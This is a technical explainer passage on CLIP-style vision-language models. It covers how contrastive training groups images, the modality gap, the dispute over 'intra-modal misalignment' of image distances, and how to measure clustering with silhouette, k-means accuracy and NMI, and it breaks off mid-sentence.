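# Whether clusters in frozen CLIP features show what a vision-language model uses

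## The model, the clusters and the three claims to keep apart

A CLIP-style model consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained together so that an image and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

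When researchers run labelled photographs through the image network, the features of photographs from one object class often end up closer to each other than to those from other classes. Such a group is a class cluster. A difference between the dog and cat clusters doesn't by itself show that the model has a concept of a dog, or that a chatbot built on the model uses that difference to answer questions about dogs. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on how the model produces its features and what happens to them afterwards.

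### Two encoders and one loss

In most current models, the image encoder is a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder also processes the pieces of a caption as a sequence. Each encoder condenses its input into a single vector, called an embedding, and embeddings from both encoders have the same number of entries. The model divides each embedding by its length, so all embeddings have length 1 and differ only in direction.

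The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) writes it as the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For unit-length vectors that product is 1, so the cosine equals the dot product. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and -1 for opposite ones.

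Training works on batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. Let $x_i$ be the unit-length embedding of image $i$ and $t_j$ that of caption $j$. Of the $N \times N$ possible pairings, only the $N$ with $i=j$ actually occurred in the data. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, write the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as the average of two terms. In slightly simpler notation:

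$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(L_{\text{cap}} + L_{\text{img}})$$

$$L_{\text{cap}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(x_i \cdot t_j/\tau)} \qquad L_{\text{img}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(x_j \cdot t_i/\tau)}$$

The fraction in $L_{\text{cap}}$ is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ out of all captions in the batch. The fraction in $L_{\text{img}}$ is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. Both loss terms shrink as true pairs move closer together and false pairs move apart.

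The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose an image has similarity 0.27 with one caption and 0.24 with another. At $\tau = 0.07$, the starting value Radford and colleagues used, the odds for the first caption are about 3 to 2. At $\tau = 0.01$ they are about 20 to 1. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training along with its other parameters, and a cap keeps the multiplier $1/\tau$ from passing 100. Each training batch had 32,768 image-caption pairs, so each image's true caption was compared with 32,767 false ones.

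This loss uses no class labels. Class clusters form as a by-product, because many captions name the same kinds of object. Many larger systems now take their image encoder from the SigLIP line, which uses a variation of CLIP's loss. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a current pair of image and text encoders whose training data contained 10 billion images and 12 billion texts in 109 languages.

"Frozen" means that the encoder's weights stay fixed during the study, so the same image always yields the same features. "Features" here covers both the final embedding and the activations inside the encoder. *Probing the Latent World* (2026), a study of the video encoder V-JEPA 2, explains why freezing matters. If the encoder could still learn, it might adapt its output to the module the researchers attached, and any neat separation they found could be a result of the experiment itself. Freezing prevents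 this, but the attached module can still learn things of its own.

### Choosing a class by its caption

CLIP can sort images into classes it was not trained to predict, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per class, such as "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat.", and the model picks the class whose caption embedding is most similar to the image embedding. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of a thousand object classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

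For two classes the rule reduces to one line. The difference between the two scores is

$$\frac{x \cdot t_{\text{dog}}}{\tau} - \frac{x \cdot t_{\text{cat}}}{\tau} = \frac{x \cdot (t_{\text{dog}} - t_{\text{cat}})}{\tau}$$

and the answer is "dog" if this is positive and "cat" if it is negative. The vector $t_{\text{dog}} - t_{\text{cat}}$ does not depend on the image at all; it is settled once somebody has written the two captions. The image enters only through its dot product with that one vector. Whatever part of the image embedding is perpendicular to it has no influence on which of the two classes wins, however large that part is and however neatly it divides the images into groups. (A large perpendicular part does take up some of the fixed length of 1, which makes the margin smaller and the model less confident. It cannot flip the sign.)

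With more classes, the text embeddings form the rows of a matrix $W$, and the scores are $Wx/\tau$, so the model acts as a linear classifier. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a classifier from a description of the classes. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) treats the prompts as linear probes. A linear probe is usually a linear classifier that researchers fit to frozen features with labelled examples. The prompts give a classifier of the same form, but its weights come from the text encoder instead of from fitting to labelled examples.

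On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, the zero-shot classifier scored 10 to 25 percentage points below a fully supervised linear classifier fitted to CLIP's features. It came within 3 points on only five. The features supported distinctions that the text-derived weights did not make. Some of the gap may come from the fitted classifier learning quirks of each dataset, but these results make it hard to assume that whatever is in the features also shows up in the answer.

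Crabbé and colleagues faced the same problem when they found outlier features in many CLIP encoders. These are components of the output vector far larger than the average component. They pointed out that the outliers might not affect the class scores despite their size, because they could lie in the null space of $W$, the set of directions that $W$ maps to zero. So they decomposed $W$ and scored each direction by both the weight it gets in the classifier and how closely image embeddings align with it on average. In the robust zero-shot models, one direction stood out on the combined score, and they concluded that the outliers do affect the class scores.

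### Two systems that take in the features

A rule that turns features into an answer is a readout, and two broad kinds of system supply one.

The first, the dual encoder, outputs the similarity itself. A search engine ranks pictures by it, and a filter discards anything that scores below a threshold. The deployed score is the number such a system outputs in practice.

In the second, a language model takes the image features as part of its input and writes an answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early and much-copied example. LLaVA multiplies the patch features of a CLIP encoder by a trainable matrix, which gives each patch a vector of the same size as the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes these vectors as it does word embeddings. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Qwen2.5-VL, a later model from Alibaba,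 where the patch vectors go into the context like the embedding of any other token.

The dual encoder compares one pooled vector per image with captions, while LLaVA-style models receive a vector for every patch, often from an earlier layer. In the LLaVA-1.5 set-up that *OnceSelect* (2026) uses, each patch is represented by 1,024 numbers from CLIP's penultimate layer, which a small two-layer network maps to the 4,096 numbers that the language model takes as input. A cluster plot of CLIP's final embeddings, the ones it compares with captions, therefore shows vectors that this language model never receives. Qwen3-VL differs even more from the dual encoder. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them into the first three layers of the language model.

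"Frozen" can also describe an encoder that the builders leave unchanged while they train the language model around it. The 4B, 12B and 27B versions of Google's Gemma 3 share one such encoder, a SigLIP model of about 400 million parameters. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) calls it a "pure" SigLIP encoder, in contrast to InternVL3's encoder, which was altered by joint training with the language model. "Pure" is not quite accurate, because the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the team fine-tuned the encoder on visual-assistant data. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes frozen encoders in all the models except the 12B, which has no separate encoder to study and instead feeds raw image patches through a single matrix multiplication. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) names Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab,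 as another large model that also has no separate encoder.

Other developers train the encoder further. Qwen3-VL starts from SigLIP 2. Its developers first train only the connecting layers, then train every component together on roughly two trillion tokens. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), which compares model families, notes that InternVL3.5's developers also train the encoder jointly. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) calls the evidence on freezing in multimodal language models mixed, but reports large gains from unfreezing for its own model, which produces embeddings for search.

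A researcher can freeze any of these encoders for the length of a study, but should use the one inside the vision-language model in question. Clusters in the public SigLIP 2 weights are evidence about SigLIP 2, and the encoder inside Qwen3-VL is now a different network.

### Grouping, decodability and use

For example, a family might search their photo library with a CLIP-style model. They photograph their dog mostly in the garden and their cat mostly on the sofa.

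The claim that dog pictures lie close together in the embedding space, away from cat pictures, is about grouping. It can be tested with a distance measure such as the silhouette score, which compares each picture's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. A good score doesn't show whether the dog pictures are grouped by the dog or by something else they share, such as a lawn.

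The next claim is that a property, such as whether a picture was taken indoors or outdoors, is decodable from the embedding. This means that a stated kind of readout predicts the property from the features better than suitable controls do, which can be tested with a probe. A property can be decodable without clusters, since it can vary smoothly along one direction without splitting the pictures into groups. Clusters do give some support for decodability, because if two classes form tight, well-separated clusters, even a crude probe will tell them apart.

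The last claim is that the search box relies on the setting, so that a picture of the dog on the sofa would rank lower for "a dog" than a picture of the same dog on the lawn. This is a claim about use, which neither a distance measure nor a probe tests. An intervention tests it by changing the setting, in the picture or in the features, while keeping everything else the same and checking whether the output changes.

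For the search box, we can calculate in advance what the result depends on. If moving the dog indoors shifts its embedding by some vector $\delta$, the margin between "dog" and "cat" shifts by $\delta \cdot (t_{\text{dog}} - t_{\text{cat}})/\tau$. When $\delta$ is perpendicular to the difference between the caption embeddings, the choice does not depend on the setting, however easily a probe could decode it. If the user instead compares "a photo taken outdoors" with "a photo taken indoors", the same $\delta$ may determine the result. The pictures, encoder and features are the same in both searches, and only the readout differs. A language model has no such short formula, so we have to run the system to find out what its output depends on.

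The claim that "the model uses the setting" is therefore incomplete unless it names the readout. *Readout Blindness* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an image and two captions that differed only in which object was to the left of the other. CLIP's deployed score picked the correct caption 49.64% of the time, where guessing gives about 50%. Li and colleagues recovered the direction far more accurately from the frozen encoder, without any training, by locating each named object among the patch features and comparing the positions. Their method starts from the patches and the score from the pooled vector, so the direction may be lost in the pooling or in the comparison with the captions. On the same test, two language models that chose the likelier caption scored higher than CLIP, with 65.80% for LLaVA-1.5 and 74.76% for Qwen3.6. Whether left and right affect the output therefore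 depends on which of these systems is used.

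## How contrastive training groups images, and by which properties

CLIP's loss compares images only with captions. Working out what one training step does to one image embedding helps explain why two photographs of dogs still end up close to each other.

### The pull and the push in one training step

Take image $i$ and the half of the loss in which the model picks a caption for it. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the model currently gives to caption $j$. The image adds $-\log p_{ii}$ to the loss, which written out is

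$$\ell_i = -\frac{x_i \cdot t_i}{\tau} + \log \sum_{j} \exp(x_i \cdot t_j/\tau)$$

The direction that lowers this fastest is minus the gradient:

$$-\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(t_i - \sum_{j} p_{ij}\, t_j\Big)$$

The term $t_i$ pulls the image towards its own caption. The sum pushes it away from the average of all the captions in the batch, weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose the batch has three captions: "a dog on the grass" (the true one), "a puppy in a garden" and "a red bus", with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The bracket then comes to $0.4\,t_{\text{grass}} - 0.3\,t_{\text{puppy}} - 0.1\,t_{\text{bus}}$. The puppy caption pushes three times as hard as the bus caption, because the model is more likely to confuse it with the true one. When the true caption's probability reaches 1, the bracket is zero and the image stops moving. (Embeddings have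 length 1, so only the part of this vector that runs along the surface of the sphere has any effect.)

The other half of the loss, in which the model picks an image for each caption, also adds a combination of caption embeddings, and the other images in the batch affect only the weights in that combination. In *IsoCLIP*, Magistri, Goswami and colleagues (2026) do the calculation one step earlier, before the matrix that maps the image encoder's output into the space shared with text. They find one term that draws the image towards its caption and another that involves only the image's own vector and keeps its length fixed, so neither term attracts one image to another.

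Images therefore come together indirectly, through their captions. Suppose images $a$ and $b$ are in the same batch. If both were at the same position $x$, their losses would differ by only

$$\ell_a(x) - \ell_b(x) = \frac{x \cdot (t_b - t_a)}{\tau}$$

because the sum over captions is the same for both. With identical captions the difference is zero everywhere, so this half of the loss gives the two images the same destination. With similar captions the difference is small before the division by $\tau$, but at $\tau = 0.01$ two caption embeddings only 0.1 apart can still make the losses differ by up to 10. Training can therefore bring dog photos together and, within the group, separate the dog on the lawn from the dog on the sofa.

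Each encoder applies the same weights to every input, which also helps to group similar images. Training adjusts these weights, so a change that moves one dog photo's embedding towards its caption's embedding tends to move those of similar-looking photos the same way. The text encoder likewise tends to give similar embeddings to captions that share words. The word "dog", repeated in many captions, therefore has much of the same effect as a class label.

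The gradient also indicates which properties the groups will follow. Suppose all caption embeddings in the batch share a component $c$, so that $t_j = c + r_j$. The probabilities add up to 1, so $c$ cancels and the bracket becomes $r_i - \sum_j p_{ij} r_j$. If every caption included "a photo of", for example, the phrase would not help this half of the loss separate images. The loss directly rewards the encoder for separating images by a property when captions mention that property and differ in it. Other properties can still enter the embedding because they correlate with something captions mention or because the network never removes them.

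### Spectral clustering on the graph of pairs

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph*, turned the idea of indirect attraction into a theorem. Spectral clustering is a way of finding groups in a graph, a set of points with links of different strengths between them. It gives each point a vector $z_i$ so that strongly linked points get nearby vectors. If $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between points $i$ and $j$, the quantity to minimise is

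$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + E(z)$$

*UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) gives the identity for writing the first term in this form when links are symmetric. The term $E(z)$ keeps the vectors from all collapsing into one point.

Tan and colleagues first proved the result for SimCLR, which trains on images alone. SimCLR makes altered copies of each photograph and treats copies of the same photograph as a matching pair. In the graph, the strength of a link between two images is the probability that SimCLR pairs them. Minimising SimCLR's loss is then the same as minimising the quantity above, with an $E(z)$ that pushes points apart. The proof uses the fact that $\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,a\cdot b$ for vectors of length 1, so a high similarity means a short distance, and the exponentials in the loss become a Gaussian function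 of distance.

In CLIP's graph, the points are images and captions, and the links are the training pairs. Tan and colleagues prove that CLIP's objective is a "generalized" spectral clustering of this graph, meaning that links can be asymmetric. In their example, ten dog images share the caption "dog". The link from each image to the caption has weight 1, while the link from the caption to each image has weight 1/10. No link joins two images, but training pulls all ten toward their shared caption.

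The theorem assumes a finite number of images and captions, all compared at once, whereas CLIP compares only the pairs in one batch. It also assumes that images and captions are sampled evenly, but CLIP samples them in pairs. Tan and colleagues expect this difference in sampling to be negligible on good data.

A bigger problem, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the graph may contain a huge number of isolated links, where an image has a caption that no other image shares. Two dog photos with differently worded captions then have no path between them. The attraction term is minimized once each image's embedding matches its own caption's, wherever the two pairs are relative to each other. Tan and colleagues suggest that the encoders' built-in tendencies group such pairs by meaning. So the theorem explains clusters where captions repeat, but for the many images with unique captions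 the explanation depends on the shared weights. They also point to LaCLIP, a CLIP variant that randomly swaps captions for rewritten versions. They argue that the rewrites give the graph more clusters of similar objects. LaCLIP's zero-shot accuracy did improve, though more varied text could help for other reasons.

The name "spectral clustering" can also mislead. The theorem describes what the loss rewards, but CLIP's training never sorts images into discrete groups or sets their number. Anyone who wants such groups has to divide the images afterwards.

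### The narrow cone and the gap between images and text

If we plot image and caption embeddings together, the largest division is usually between images and captions, so photos of dogs are far from the word "dog". *Mind the Gap* (2022) named this the modality gap. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) measures it as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which as few as two of the embedding's dimensions were often enough to separate images from texts perfectly.

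Part of the gap between image and text features exists before training starts. *Mind the Gap* reports that the outputs of a deep network fill only a narrow cone, so the average cosine similarity between two outputs is well above 0. This holds for networks with random weights, even when the inputs are random noise. Each random initialization gives a different cone, so the outputs of an image encoder and a text encoder start in different cones.

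Researchers disagree about why training doesn't then close the gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews several explanations, including that training gets stuck in local minima, arrangements that no small change improves. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation that removes the suspected causes, such as the separate cones at the start, and still ends with a gap. It proposes the name "contrastive gap" because the contrastive loss seems to produce the gap.

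The cancellation in the gradient makes this less surprising. Adding the same vector $c$ to every caption embedding changes all of an image's scores equally, so the probabilities of its captions stay the same. The other half of the loss stays the same too if all images have the same component along $c$. Along such a direction the loss hardly changes when the captions as a whole move closer to the images. (The calculation is only approximate, because the embeddings must keep length 1.)

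A smaller modality gap doesn't reliably make a better model. *Mind the Gap* found that widening the gap can improve zero-shot accuracy. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* describes a method that narrows it and improves zero-shot accuracy too. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew, but zero-shot performance followed a different pattern.

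The cone matters for clustering because it inflates similarities. Let $m$ be the average image embedding. The average dot product over all pairs of images is exactly $\lVert m \rVert^2$, so in a narrow cone two unrelated photographs can have a similarity of 0.8 or more. A similarity value is only informative when compared with values for other pairs from the same model. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, added a constant vector to a set of modified image embeddings before rescaling them to length 1. The typical similarity rose clearly, but performance did not change significantly.

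### Embeddings as sums of parts

The caption "a photo of a dog" has to match dogs on lawns and dogs on sofas. One arrangement that makes this easy is additive: the embedding is roughly one vector for the object plus one for the setting, one for the colour and so on. If $c_i$ is the value of property $i$ in an image, then

$$z \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}$$

With two animals and two settings, this means that adding the dog-to-cat shift and the lawn-to-sofa shift to the average embedding for a dog on a lawn gives the average embedding for a cat on a sofa. The four averages form a parallelogram, which is a rectangle if the two shifts are perpendicular.

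Uselis and colleagues prove that this structure is necessary for a strict kind of generalisation. They consider a fixed encoder, $k$ properties with two values each, and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on some of the $2^k$ combinations. They assume that the classifiers label every combination correctly, including the unseen ones, and that training on any permitted set of combinations gives exactly the same probabilities. One kind of permitted set contains a starting combination and the $k$ combinations that differ from it in a single property, such as the dog on the lawn, the cat on the lawn and the dog on the sofa. Under these assumptions, the embeddings must be sums of parts, and the shifts for different properties must be perpendicular. The converse also holds in this two-valued setting.

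The proof uses the known fact that gradient descent, on data a linear classifier can separate, tends towards the boundary with the widest margin. If the boundary stays the same whichever permitted examples we use, every example must lie exactly at the margin. Changing the setting then can't change an image's distance from the boundary between dog and cat.

The theorem does not prove that CLIP meets these assumptions. To test how closely real models' embeddings match a sum of parts, Uselis and colleagues estimated each part by averaging the embeddings of all images that share a value, such as all the red ones. They tested CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models (DINO models learn from images without captions) on controlled image sets such as dSprites, which varies the shape, size, colour, orientation and position of simple figures. Sums of parts explained 0.4 to 0.6 of the variation, against 0.12 to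 0.42 for a random baseline. The researchers measured this after discarding the directions that their linear classifiers did not use and evening out the rest, so the shares don't describe the whole embedding.

The shifts for different properties were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an encoder with random weights. Models with a more additive structure were also more accurate on unseen combinations when Uselis and colleagues fitted the classifiers on 10% of all combinations. This correlation across models doesn't show that the structure causes the accuracy. The DINO models, which are trained without captions, also fit the pattern, so captions can't be its only source.

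### The dispute over distances between images

A class cluster depends on distances between images, which the loss does not include. Mistretta and colleagues argue that CLIP therefore leaves these distances uncontrolled, and call the result intra-modal misalignment. In their argument, two captions that fit an image equally well are both at a cosine distance $r$ (1 minus the similarity) from it, but the captions can be anywhere from 0 to $2r$ apart. The same reasoning applies to two images that share a caption.

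The upper limit holds for ordinary distances but is not quite right for cosine distances, where it should be $2r(2-r)$ as long as the similarity isn't negative. This correction makes the argument stronger. If two images each have a similarity of 0.27 with a caption, $r$ is 0.73 and the images can be up to 1.85 apart, out of a possible 2, so one caption on its own hardly limits where two images lie relative to each other.

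Herzog and Wang reply that every image has a similarity to many captions, not just one. Put the embeddings of $d$ captions into the rows of a square matrix $T$, where $d$ is the number of entries in an embedding, and put the image embeddings into the rows of $X$. The table of similarities between the captions and the images is

$$S = T X^\top$$

If $T$ has an inverse, we can recover the images from the captions and the table, and then compute every similarity between images:

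$$X^\top = T^{-1} S \qquad\qquad S_{\text{images}} = X X^\top$$

(Herzog and Wang's version of the middle step omits a transpose, which doesn't affect the argument.) In two dimensions, an arrow's similarities to two arrows that point in different directions determine its direction, unless those two are exactly opposite. Together, $S$ and $T$ determine the distances between images.

Herzog and Wang say that $T$ is invertible because all its rows are different unit vectors, but these caption vectors must also be linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. For example, an image vector's similarities to three different caption vectors in a horizontal plane don't determine its height. A huge collection of captions may well contain $d$ independent ones, but in a narrow cone they may be nearly parallel, and the inverse then magnifies small errors. With two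 captions 0.1 apart, an error of 0.01 in one similarity can shift the recovered image by about 0.1.

The method in their appendix uses only the table $S$, without the known captions. A matrix decomposition of $S$ gives the image embeddings up to an unknown linear transformation. Since every image embedding must have length 1, each image gives one equation for finding that transformation. With $d = 512$ there are $512 \times 513/2 = 131{,}328$ unknowns, so the method needs at least that many images, and they must be varied enough to give independent equations. It fails if all images have exactly the same component along one direction, an extreme version of the cone, because we could then stretch that component and shrink the rest without changing any image's length. This failure would be fairly harmless, since it would change the similarities between images but not their ranking.

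A more serious limit is that the proof takes the similarities between images and captions as given. The loss rewards a high probability for the right caption, and many different similarity tables $S$ can achieve that. Each table may fix its own distances between images without making those distances useful. Herzog and Wang's algebra shows that image distances are not free to vary once the image-text similarities are settled, but experiments are needed to show whether a trained model's distances are useful.

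Mistretta and colleagues tested whether CLIP's distances between images separate dogs from cats as well as its distances between images and captions do. They started with 25,000 photographs of dogs and cats, and removed images until each caption, "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat", was closer to every remaining photo of its animal than to any photo of the other. Then they used each dog photo as a query to search for other dogs. The mean average precision (mAP) of this search was 83.1%. It would have been 100% if every query had ranked all the dogs ahead of all the cats, as the dog caption did.

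Herzog and Wang repeated the experiment and added DINO models, which learn by comparing images with images. The retrieval rows show mAP and the others show accuracy, in per cent. One-shot and sixteen-shot mean one and sixteen labelled photos per class.

| Test | CLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | DINOv3 ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with a caption as query | 99.3 | – | – |
| Retrieval with a photo as query | 87.1 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
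| Zero-shot classification | 99.6 | – | – |
| One-shot classification | 84.2 | 76.2 | 80.2 |
| Sixteen-shot classification | 99.7 | 97.3 | 97.8 |

DINO's training compares images directly, yet both DINO models score lower than CLIP when the query is a photo, so the lack of an image-image term in CLIP's loss is a poor explanation for its 87.1. Herzog and Wang attribute the score to the ambiguity of the query. A photo of a dog on a sofa could be a request for dogs, sofas or indoor scenes, while the caption "a photo of a dog" is unambiguous. CLIP's rise from 84.2 to 99.7 fits this account, since sixteen examples share little except the animal. The rise also shows that the image embeddings separate dogs from cats almost perfectly once we know which direction to measure along.

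Mistretta and colleagues found further evidence by turning each query photo into text. They adjusted an invented word in "a photo of ..." until the text embedding resembled the photo's embedding. Searching with the text embedding instead of the photo's own raised the average mAP across 15 datasets by 2 to 3 points, for example from 52.0 to 55.3 with CLIP ViT-L/14. The invented words contain no new information about the image, so they credit the gain to distances between text and images being better calibrated than distances between images. The gain nearly disappeared with SLIP, a model whose loss also compares altered copies of the same image (35.1 against 35.3 for the smaller SLIP model).

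Herzog and Wang think the invented word helps because it reduces the image to something like a single noun. To test this more simply, they embedded "a photo of" followed by each ImageNet class name, found the directions along which these text embeddings vary most, and kept only the part of each image embedding that lies along the top half of those directions. When they compared images using what remained, the average mAP for CLIP ViT-L/14 rose from 53.7 to 61.3, while the invented words reached 57.0 on the same datasets. The gain was about as large for SigLIP 2, whose training includes an image-image term (58.6 to 64.4), as for the original SigLIP, which lacks one (57.2 to 62.8). SLIP also improved, from 35.6 to 39.4.

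This makes it hard to treat such gains as a sign of misalignment, but the explanation in terms of nouns does not easily explain all of them. The projection also helped CLIP on textures, scenes and satellite images, although ImageNet's classes are mostly objects. The projection may remove directions that are unhelpful for many kinds of label. *IsoCLIP* reports a similar improvement without using class names. Magistri and colleagues multiplied the two matrices that map images and text into the shared space, and discarded the directions that the product stretches most and least. With CLIP ViT-B/16, the average mAP over 13 datasets rose from 46.3 to 52.8. On dogs and cats, the overlap between same-class and different-class similarities fell from 0.464 to 0.293.

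Magistri and colleagues interpret this as correcting misalignment. But they chose how many directions to discard by testing retrieval on Caltech101, a dataset of object categories, so the method could also be favouring object classes over other properties of the image. The method made text-to-image retrieval worse. Just using the features from before the final matrix raised the average to 48.4, which is relevant to LLaVA-style models because they also use features from before that matrix.

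None of these comparisons trains the same model on the same data with and without an image-image term, so the effect of that term is still unsettled. Herzog and Wang say that their experiments don't strictly disprove misalignment. The experiments do show that low same-class similarity is weak evidence for misalignment, because it also occurs in models trained on image pairs.

### Several groupings in one set of embeddings

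If a single dog photo is an ambiguous query, then "the" clusters of an embedding space are ambiguous too. Additive structure makes this easy to see. When the shifts for different properties are perpendicular, the squared distance between two images is the sum of the squared differences in each part. Take the family's photos from the previous section, and suppose that the shift from dog to cat has length 0.6 and the shift from lawn to sofa has length 0.3. The squared distances are then:

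| Two photos with | Whole embedding | Animal direction only | Setting direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same animal, different settings | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| different animals, the same setting | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| different animals, different settings | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

In the whole embedding, the photos group by animal, because changing the animal shifts the embedding further than changing the setting. Along the setting direction alone, they group by lawn and sofa, and the animals mix completely. If the setting shift were longer, the photos would group by setting in the whole embedding, even though it would contain the same information about the animal. The visible clusters follow whichever property spreads these images out most, which depends on the choice of images as well as on the model. If all the photos came from the lawn, for example, they couldn't group by setting.

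Artistic style or text in the image could form groups in the same way, if the embedding has a direction for it and the images differ along that direction. Uselis and colleagues give an example using DINOv3 and dSprites, a dataset of simple figures. They kept only squares at one vertical position and looked at the main directions of variation among them. Horizontal position, size and colour each followed a nearly constant direction, and together they formed a grid. We could divide this grid into groups by size or by colour, and neither division would be more correct.

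We can also use words to choose the property by which images are grouped. Herzog and Wang's projection uses class names, but the same construction works with any list of captions. With captions such as "a photo taken at night" and "a photo taken at dawn", the projection would keep the directions along which the captions differ, and images compared along those directions should group by time of day. This can work only to the extent that the image embeddings vary along the same directions as the captions.

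Herzog and Wang measured the reverse case, in which a projection chosen for object names discards information about the background. They used CLIP ViT-L/14 to search BDD100k, a collection of street scenes from driving, for images with the same weather or time of day. Projecting onto class-name directions lowered mAP by 2.3 points for weather and 1.0 for time of day, although it had raised the same model's average by 7.6 points on the other datasets. The original distances therefore held some information about weather and light that the class-name directions lacked. The drops are small, so the projection kept most of the information useful for this search.

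They also gave the projected embeddings to a system that writes captions from CLIP embeddings. For street scenes at night, the captions named the main objects and left out that it was dark.

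## Measuring how strongly the features cluster

The same embeddings can group photos by animal, setting or light, so the claim that "the features cluster by class" is testable only after the vectors, distance and labels are fixed. It is safer to plot the features last, because a plot can make clusters look obvious. The earlier steps are to choose the vectors, normalise and centre them, compute scores in the full space, and compare those scores with baselines that should have no class clusters.

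### Choosing the vector and the distance

A vision transformer produces several vectors for the same image. The class token is an extra token that the encoder processes together with the image patches, and its output serves as a summary of the image. In CLIP, a final matrix turns this summary into the projected embedding, which CLIP compares with captions. Researchers can also average the outputs for all the patches.

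This choice can change the result. Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) clustered the features of several frozen encoders in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*. One was a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. On photos of nine kinds of object, agreement between clusters and labels was 38 for MAE's class token and 44 for its averaged patches, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. When the researchers pasted each object onto the background of another photo from the same class, the class token scored higher, 29 to 25.

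Clustering should be measured on the vectors that the claim is about. For a search engine that ranks pictures by similarity to a caption, these are the projected embeddings. For a LLaVA-style language model, they are the patch vectors that the model receives.

The next step is to divide each vector by its length, as CLIP does. The image embeddings lie in a narrow cone, and subtracting their average removes the component they share. The average should come from images only, since captions lie elsewhere in the space. Suppose that images have a cosine similarity of 0.9 within a class and 0.8 between two equally large classes. After centring and rescaling to length 1, the similarities are about 0.33 and -0.33. These numbers are easier to read, but the clusters are no stronger, because centring doesn't change the straight-line distances between images and the rescaling here stretches them all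 by the same factor.

### Four scores and how they fail

The silhouette score compares two average distances for each image $i$. Let $a(i)$ be its mean distance to the other images in its own group, and $b(i)$ its mean distance to the images in the nearest other group. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

and the score for the dataset is the average over all images. A value near 1 means compact groups far apart, a value near 0 means that other groups are about as close as an image's own, and a negative value means that another group is closer.

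The silhouette depends on which distance measure is used. In the example with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, the cosine distances are 0.1 and 0.2, which give a silhouette of 0.5. The straight-line distances between the same vectors are $\sqrt{0.2}$ and $\sqrt{0.4}$, which give a silhouette of 0.29. A silhouette reported without its distance measure is therefore hard to interpret.

A silhouette score is computed over groups, which don't have to come from labels. Lowe and colleagues computed it for groups that a clustering algorithm had found, so it measures how compact those groups are, regardless of what their members have in common. With class labels, it measures how compact the classes are. Either way, the score is higher for round groups of similar size and lower for a class that forms a long curve or several separate clumps.

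K-means accuracy measures how well clusters found without labels match the labelled classes. The k-means algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić, 2024) scores groupings with the usual method, the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each cluster with one class so that as many images as possible are in the cluster paired with their class. The accuracy is the share of images for which this is true.

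Normalised mutual information (NMI) doesn't need a pairing. It measures how much knowing an image's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its class. If $U$ is the cluster and $V$ the class, a common version is

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(U;V)}{H(U) + H(V)}$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $I(U;V)$ is the reduction in bits.

The family's photo library shows how these scores can mislead. Suppose there are 50 dog photos, 40 of them from the lawn, and 50 cat photos, 40 of them from the sofa. If the embeddings group purely by setting, one cluster has 40 dogs and 10 cats and the other has 10 dogs and 40 cats. The k-means accuracy for "dog or cat" is then 80%, although the animal played no part in the grouping. NMI has a further weakness, which appears if we put every photo in a cluster of its own:

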